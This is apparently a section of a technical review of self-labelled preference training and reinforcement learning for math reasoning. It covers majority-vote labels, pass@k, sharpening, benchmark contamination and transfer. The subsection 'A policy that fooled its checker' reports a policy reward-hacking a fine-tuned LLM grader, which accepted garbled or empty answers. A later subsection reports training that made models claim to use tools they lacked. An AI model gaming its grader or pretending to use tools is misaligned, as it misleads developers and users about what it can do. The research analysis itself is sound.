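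Suppose the model writes eight solutions to the pencil problem. Five end in 54, two in 44 and one in 52. A solution ending in 54 becomes the chosen response and the one ending in 52 the rejected response. ScPO multiplies the Iterative RPO loss for this pair by the difference in votes divided by the total, (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5, so pairs with a clearer majority have more influence on training. ScPO leaves out problems where the most common answer has too few votes.

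Prasad and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3 8B for two rounds with different sources of labels. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with greedy decoding.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2 | 14.5 |
| Learned reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| Majority vote | 63.9 | 19.7 |
| Stored answers | 64.3 | 20.3 |

Majority voting did almost as well as using the stored answers, although it also used new problems written by a model. Those problems don't fully explain the result on GSM8K, because both methods used only original problems in the first round, when majority voting scored 61.0% and the stored answers scored 61.4%.

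The learned reward model did worse, even though its training data included problems from GSM8K and MATH. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles unlike that data, one round of training with the reward model's labels barely changed the instruction-tuned Llama's accuracy, which went from 11.6% to 11.3%. Majority voting raised it to 17.0%. Experiments by Gao and colleagues showed that learned reward models are also vulnerable to over-optimisation.

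Voting works best when the model is already fairly accurate. On MATH, only about a quarter of the original problems had a clear majority answer. When Prasad and colleagues required an answer to win half of the votes, they got 1,800 pairs and 17.4% accuracy after one round. Requiring 70% made the labels more reliable but left only 700 pairs, and accuracy was lower, at 14.8%.

Another option is to use DPO's implicit reward. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a chat model already trained with one round of DPO writes 16 responses to each prompt. The method, DICE, scores each response by how much the last round of training raised its log-probability. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair for the next round.

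Without correction, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the score, which reduced the difference to 21 characters. They also mixed in UltraFeedback pairs from the original training. After two rounds, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama 3 8B model and from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr 7B.

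On 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. These were chat responses, which often have no single right answer. Using the implicit reward to label answers in mathematics would be riskier, because a confident error that became more likely in the last round could score highly in the next. Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which the model grades its own responses, have a similar weakness.

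### How errors reinforce themselves

When a model helps to label its own training data, a mistake in one round can make the same mistake more likely in the next. Suppose 40% of the solutions to a problem give the right answer, 50% share the same wrong answer and 10% give other wrong answers. With enough samples, majority voting will choose the shared wrong answer. If each round reaches the ideal solution of the KL-penalised problem with $\beta = 1$ and a reward of 1 for the chosen answer, the share of right solutions changes as follows:

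| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct stored answer | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
| Majority vote | 40% | 22% | 10% | 4% |

On problems where the most common answer is right, majority voting would instead make the model more reliable. If training on one problem did not affect the model's answers to others, it would only make the model settle on the answers it already favoured. Single-solution accuracy could rise, but majority-vote accuracy would stay the same.

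Prasad and colleagues' second round resembles this pattern. Accuracy from a single greedy solution rose on both datasets, while majority-vote accuracy fell from 71.5% to 71.1% on GSM8K and from 25.7% to 24.6% on MATH. The share of votes for the most common answer also grew with each round. A third round added little.

The first round does not fit the pattern, though. It raised majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K from 51.8% to 71.5%, so the model must have learned something that carried over to other problems. That could include better reasoning, but also simpler skills that a base model may lack, such as finishing a solution in the expected format.

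Chat experiments give more reason for concern. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels, iterative DPO got worse every round. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds and warn that a poorly trained implicit reward could make training collapse. They recommend mixing in the original UltraFeedback pairs, partly because a model trained only on its own labels may keep reinforcing its existing preferences.

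A fixed answer key keeps the labels from drifting, but it still accepts flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Wang and colleagues warn that self-training on these solutions may teach a model answers instead of ways to solve problems, though they didn't train a model to test this. Rao and colleagues may have seen this happen when the accuracy of their Llama 3.1 8B model declined after the first round of DPO-R1. They blame faulty reasoning, but the decline could have other causes.

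### A policy that fooled its checker

In 2025, Huang and colleagues documented a policy exploiting its checker. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics with GRPO. A rule-based checker graded each answer, and a language model then rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected. When the second checker was an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the best average accuracy on six tests was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for rules alone. Recovering some wrongly rejected answers evidently helped.

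The researchers then fine-tuned the second checker to judge answers. On a fixed set of responses that the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the right answers, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were right. But the policy trained with it reached only 55.6%. In some runs with fine-tuned checkers, the policy learned to produce patterns that the checker wrongly accepted as right answers. The researchers could detect this by comparing the checker's rewards with GPT-4o's judgements.

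In separate tests, checkers that write out reasoning before their verdict could mark even empty characters and garbled text as correct. Checkers that give a verdict directly were more robust, and a training run with one showed no reward hacking. Accuracy on ordinary responses was a poor guide to how well a checker would resist reward hacking during training, because training reinforces any response that earns a reward, including ones unlike any in the test set.

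Documented cases like this come mainly from online reinforcement learning, where a policy can be rewarded for a trick and then repeat it thousands of times. Offline preference training doesn't allow this, because the pairs contain only tricks that the model generating them already uses. But a correctness label can still make one of these tricks a chosen response. If the checker wrongly accepts one solution in 10,000, a round with 30 solutions to each of 7,500 problems would contain about 22 such solutions. If a problem has no other accepted solution, Iterative RPO's pairing rule would make the trick the chosen response in every pair for that problem, up to ten pairs on GSM8K.

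The next round samples from a model trained on those pairs, so the trick can appear in more responses. With only a few rounds, developers have time to read the chosen responses or run a second checker before training on them. Online DPO and GRPO leave almost no time for such checks.

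## Whether the gains persist outside the training setting

A higher score after training shows only that the model does better on that test, with that checker and that number of attempts. The gain can persist beyond those conditions in four ways, and each needs its own evidence.

| The gain persists | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| On new problems of the same kind | Accuracy on problems the model has never seen, in pre-training or later |
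| In other domains | Accuracy on different subjects or answer formats, before and after training |
| When the model may try many times | Share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, before and after training |
| After further training | Accuracy on the original task once the model has trained on something else, or for longer |

### How pass@k works

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ solutions, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

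$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of k solutions in which every solution is wrong. Suppose 2 of 8 solutions are right and k is 4. There are 70 ways to choose 4 solutions, and 15 of them include no right one, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 79%. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the first formula would give 68%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.

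Comparing pass@k before and after training helps to separate two kinds of gain. Training may make solutions that the model already finds more frequent, which researchers call sharpening. It may also let the model reach solutions it practically never found before. Take a test of two problems, A and B:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on A | 30% | 90% |
| Success rate on B | 2% | 0% |
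| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Accuracy on a single attempt has almost tripled, yet the untrained model solves more problems once both models get seven or more attempts.

The ideal policy in DPO's derivation makes every correct solution more likely, so it would never lower pass@k. If pass@k falls, the cause must be something the derivation leaves out, such as the small number of sampled solutions or the way training on one problem changes the answers to another.

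Sharpening is also hard to distinguish from new ability. With $\beta = 0.1$, one ideal round would raise a success rate of one in a million to about 2%. In theory, the round would only reweight solutions the model already had, but in practice the model could then solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

Pass@k also doesn't measure how varied a model's correct solutions are, because it depends only on how often the model is right. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with Qwen2.5 1.5B, comparing GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's shortest correct solution to each problem. On 100 GSM8K problems, both versions had a pass@32 of about 97%, but the GRPO model's correct solutions were more repetitive, with about 15% fewer distinct three-word sequences.

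### Majority votes in Iterative RPO

Pang and colleagues tested Iterative RPO with majority voting over 32 samples but did not report pass@k. The table shows percentage accuracy before training and after the last round.

| | Greedy, before | Greedy, after | Voting, before | Voting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 81.6 | 70.7 | 88.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.9 | 87.9 |
| MATH | 12.5 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 29.1 |

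On GSM8K, training added 26 points to greedy accuracy but only 18 to voting accuracy. Voting alone raised the untrained model's accuracy by 15 points. This suggests that part of the gain from training was sharpening, meaning that the model gives its most common answer more reliably.

The smaller gain from majority voting than from greedy decoding doesn't prove that sharpening explains the whole improvement. If training had only made each problem's most common answer more frequent, voting accuracy would have stayed at about 70.7%. It rose by 18 points, so the most common answer must have changed from wrong to right on many problems. The smaller gain from voting may also reflect a higher starting point, since training removed 59% of errors with greedy decoding and 61% with voting. On MATH, voting gained more than greedy decoding in both percentage points and share of errors removed. Only on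 ARC did voting gain less on both measures.

The voting results also don't prove that the model learned to solve new problems. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Training could swap those shares so that the right answer wins the vote, even though the model could already find it within a few attempts.

### Pass@k after reinforcement learning

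The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from reinforcement learning on correctness labels. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by GRPO. The trained models did better at small k on six mathematics benchmarks, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Tests of programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

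In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This narrowed the gap between the two models at large k but didn't close it.

With so many attempts, a model could easily reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME24, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. The base models' wide coverage is therefore not mainly luck, though the AIME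 sample is tiny.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" argues that the reasoning of a model trained with reinforcement learning already exists in its base model, because the base model assigns the trained model's solutions a high probability. The paper measured these probabilities on only two AIME24 problems. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did seem to add new reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested, presumably because DeepSeek-R1 supplied solutions the base model rarely or never wrote.

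Changing how the base model samples can produce much of the same gain without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) draws solutions from Qwen2.5-Math 7B in proportion to a power of their probability. With a power of 4, a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On MATH500, this method had a higher pass@k than the GRPO-trained model at nearly every k above 1, and at large k it matched or exceeded ordinary sampling from the base model. On 100 MATH500 problems, *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) found that 83% of the GRPO model's answers were duplicates, compared with 63% for its own version of the sampling method.

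Other studies have found no loss of coverage. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent drop in pass@5 or pass@10 on AIME and AMC after reinforcement learning. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' result, since their trained models were ahead of the base models at small k.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports results for larger values of k, up to 32. These results are averages over five benchmarks from one training run on Qwen3 1.7B.

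| k | Base model | GRPO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2% | 42.6% | 23.3 |
| 4 | 38.6% | 56.1% | 17.5 |
| 8 | 47.4% | 61.4% | 14.0 |
| 16 | 55.4% | 65.7% | 10.3 |
| 32 | 62.7% | 69.4% | 6.7 |

GRPO stays ahead throughout, but its lead shrinks by about 3.6 points with each of the last two doublings of k. If that continued, the base model would catch up at around k = 128, within the range where Yue and colleagues found that the curves cross.

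Loss of coverage is common after standard training but not inevitable. The most direct counterexample is *SetPO* (2026), which adds a diversity-preserving objective to reinforcement learning and reports a clear lead over the base model on AIME24 that holds up to pass@256.

A KL penalty does not reliably prevent pass@k from falling when k is greater than 1. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), plain GRPO gradually lowered a Llama model's pass@8 on the BIRD text-to-SQL benchmark. Adding the usual KL penalty helped on BIRD, but pass@8 still declined on Spider.

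The penalty helps explain this because it averages over the policy's responses, so a solution the policy has stopped writing contributes nothing. If the reference model splits its probability equally between two correct solutions and the policy drops one of them, the divergence is only 0.69. The divergence in the other direction, which averages over the reference model's responses, would be infinite. The paper's own methods, which use other divergences, kept pass@8 above its starting level.

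### Pass@k after preference training

Results for preference-trained models are fewer, older and less consistent. Those closest to Iterative RPO come from *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024), which fine-tuned Mistral 7B on each task's training set and then ran several rounds of DPO on the model's own correct and incorrect solutions. Greedy accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.8% to 71.0%.

The researchers then took the test problems that the later models solved and the fine-tuned model had failed, and gave the fine-tuned model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. They conclude that the later training mainly improved the model's choice among answers it could already produce. Solutions also became less varied with each round of training.

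This is good evidence that the earlier models could already solve most of the newly solved problems, given enough attempts. It doesn't show whether the later models lost the ability to solve others, because that would require sampling from both the earlier and later models on the whole test set. The evidence is also weaker for CommonsenseQA, one of the four datasets, because its questions are multiple-choice and 64 attempts would almost always include a lucky guess.

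*Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) reports the opposite of sharpening in Flan-T5-Large, an older and much smaller model. One round of DPO after fine-tuning barely changed pass@1 but clearly raised pass@10. The model also produced more solutions usable as training data for the next round. Ten attempts are too few to show what happens at the sample counts where Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake trained ones.

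*Self-Explore* (2024) fits the sharpening account better. It trained DeepSeek-Math on preferences between the model's own solutions to MATH problems. The resulting model's solutions were more alike than those of fine-tuned models, and it gained less from majority voting. With enough votes, the fine-tuned models overtook it.

*Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3 4B with DPO on correctness labels. The trained model's accuracy on MATH500 was 70.9% at pass@1 and 93.4% at pass@64, so it can evidently solve many problems that it usually gets wrong. Because the paper doesn't report pass@k for the model before DPO, the effect of training is unknown.

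One response is to reward variety during training. In *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) add a term to iterative DPO that encourages the policy to give less probability to responses typical of the previous round. They report more varied solutions and gains of 1.0 to 1.3% over the strongest alternatives on three reasoning benchmarks, across the DPO and GRPO versions of the method.

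### Contaminated benchmarks and wrong rewards

A test can overstate a gain even on problems of the same kind as the training data. If a benchmark is contaminated, meaning that its questions and answers were in the pre-training data, later training may raise the score by making the model recall answers more reliably. Memory probably plays a role in Mang and colleagues' Miracle Steps, which show how this could happen without being visible in the final score.

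Training with random rewards is one way to test whether a gain comes from the labels. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B by reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to correctness, and its MATH500 accuracy still rose by about 20 points. The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models. They suggest that training brought out habits the Qwen model already had, such as reasoning in computer code.

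*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to benchmark contamination as an explanation for the gains. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, a Qwen model could complete the rest more than half the time, but it could not do this for newer questions. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement.

These findings weaken the evidence from Qwen2.5 models on MATH500, including Tu and colleagues' comparison of iterative DPO with reinforcement learning. They matter less for Lanchantin and colleagues' gain of about 11 points, which came from Llama 3.1 8B. They also don't show that wrong rewards generally help. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K and rewarded only for correct formatting earned more reward while its performance on the real objective fell.

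A similar check for preference training would keep the same pairs but choose the preferred solution in each at random. DPO would then no longer consistently train the model to favour correct solutions, although an NLL term would still train it to imitate its own solutions. Any remaining gain would have to come from something other than correctness, such as better formatting or solutions that finish more often.

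### Small test sets

Chance can also produce apparent gains. If a model solves 30% of problems, the standard error is about 8 points on a test of 30 problems, 5 points on 100 and 2 points on 500. In *Weak-Driven Learning*, Qwen3 4B's accuracy on AIME 2025 ranged from 9.7% to 16.7% depending on the weights used in the training method, a difference of about two of the test's 30 problems.

Drawing more solutions per problem gives a more precise estimate of each problem's success rate, but it doesn't make up for having few problems. Rath and colleagues drew 32 solutions to each of 100 GSM8K problems, and a single model's score of 63.0% still had a confidence interval from 56.5% to 68.7%. Comparing two models problem by problem is more sensitive, because both attempt the same easy and hard problems. With several training runs, their design could detect differences in pass@1 of about 2 points.

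In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, several variants of GRPO differed no more from each other than runs of the same variant with different random seeds, so repeated runs also matter when comparing methods.

### Harder problems and other subjects

Gains on easy problems may not carry over to hard ones. In Rath and colleagues' experiment, GRPO on GSM8K raised pass@1 by about 5 points on new GSM8K problems and 3 points on the two easiest levels of MATH. On the two hardest levels, the trained model scored slightly lower than the starting model at every k, though the differences were within the margin of error. GRPO beat fine-tuning on those levels at small k, but only because fine-tuning had made the model worse.

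Wu and colleagues tested whether gains from iterative DPO transfer by training on GSM8K and testing on MATH's algebra problems. Overall accuracy rose with iterative DPO but fell with repeated fine-tuning. The relative gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened, which they interpret as trading performance on complex problems for gains on simple ones.

Their measure can't establish a loss of accuracy on hard problems, because it divides the gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels by accuracy on the easiest. If accuracy rose from 30% to 45% on the easiest level and from 5% to 6% on the hardest, the measure would rise from 0.83 to 0.87 even though both had improved.

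Evidence from outside mathematics is mixed. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, the GRPO model trained on mathematics had a higher pass@k than its base model on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, until k = 16. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its pass@k was clearly lower than the base model's even at fairly small k. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 1.5% on five tasks unlike their training data, but this gain is over other trained models, so it doesn't show how much any of the models improved with training.

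Shortening a model's reasoning can also affect performance differently across benchmarks. LCPO preserved accuracy in mathematics but lowered the smaller model's score on MMLU.

### Invented tools

Reasoning training can make a model less reliable at something the training never tested. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured how often models respond as if they were using tools they don't have. They wrote requests that required a specific tool, such as a live weather service, and withheld it. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one. The right response both times was to say that the necessary tool was missing.

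Training Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on GSM8K alone raised the rate of invented or misused tools on both tests, although the training problems did not involve tools. Training on tool-use tasks had a much larger effect. The table gives failure rates and the average reward on those tasks.

| | No tools available | Irrelevant tool available | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
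| Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

General instruction-following barely changed, falling from 62.4% to 59.8% on the IFEval benchmark, so an ordinary evaluation would have missed the problem.

Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step. The comparison supports a link, but the version without reasoning also learned far less of the task, so reasoning is not the only difference between the two models. The requests in the first test also name the missing tool and ask the model to use it. Some failures may therefore come from following instructions too readily.

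Correctness labels may also contribute. A solution that ends with "I can't determine this" counts as wrong, so in a preference pair it can only be the rejected response. Training on solvable problems never rewards a model for recognising one it can't solve. Yin and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they used reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much offline preference training would add to the problem.

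### After further training

They used DPO as a remedy, with preferred responses that admitted a tool was missing or used the right tool when it was available. This lowered one failure rate from 90.2% to 55.8% and the other from 100% to 71.4%, but the task reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34, which undid almost half of the earlier gain. Telling the model not to use tools it hadn't been given cut the 90.2% rate by less than 3 points.

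Later training can also erase a gain in mathematics. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on mathematics and then on chat, the gain disappeared completely. Mixing chat and mathematics in every batch avoided most of this loss, so the order of training matters as well as its content. Models trained on chat with SimPO similarly scored lower on GSM8K afterwards.
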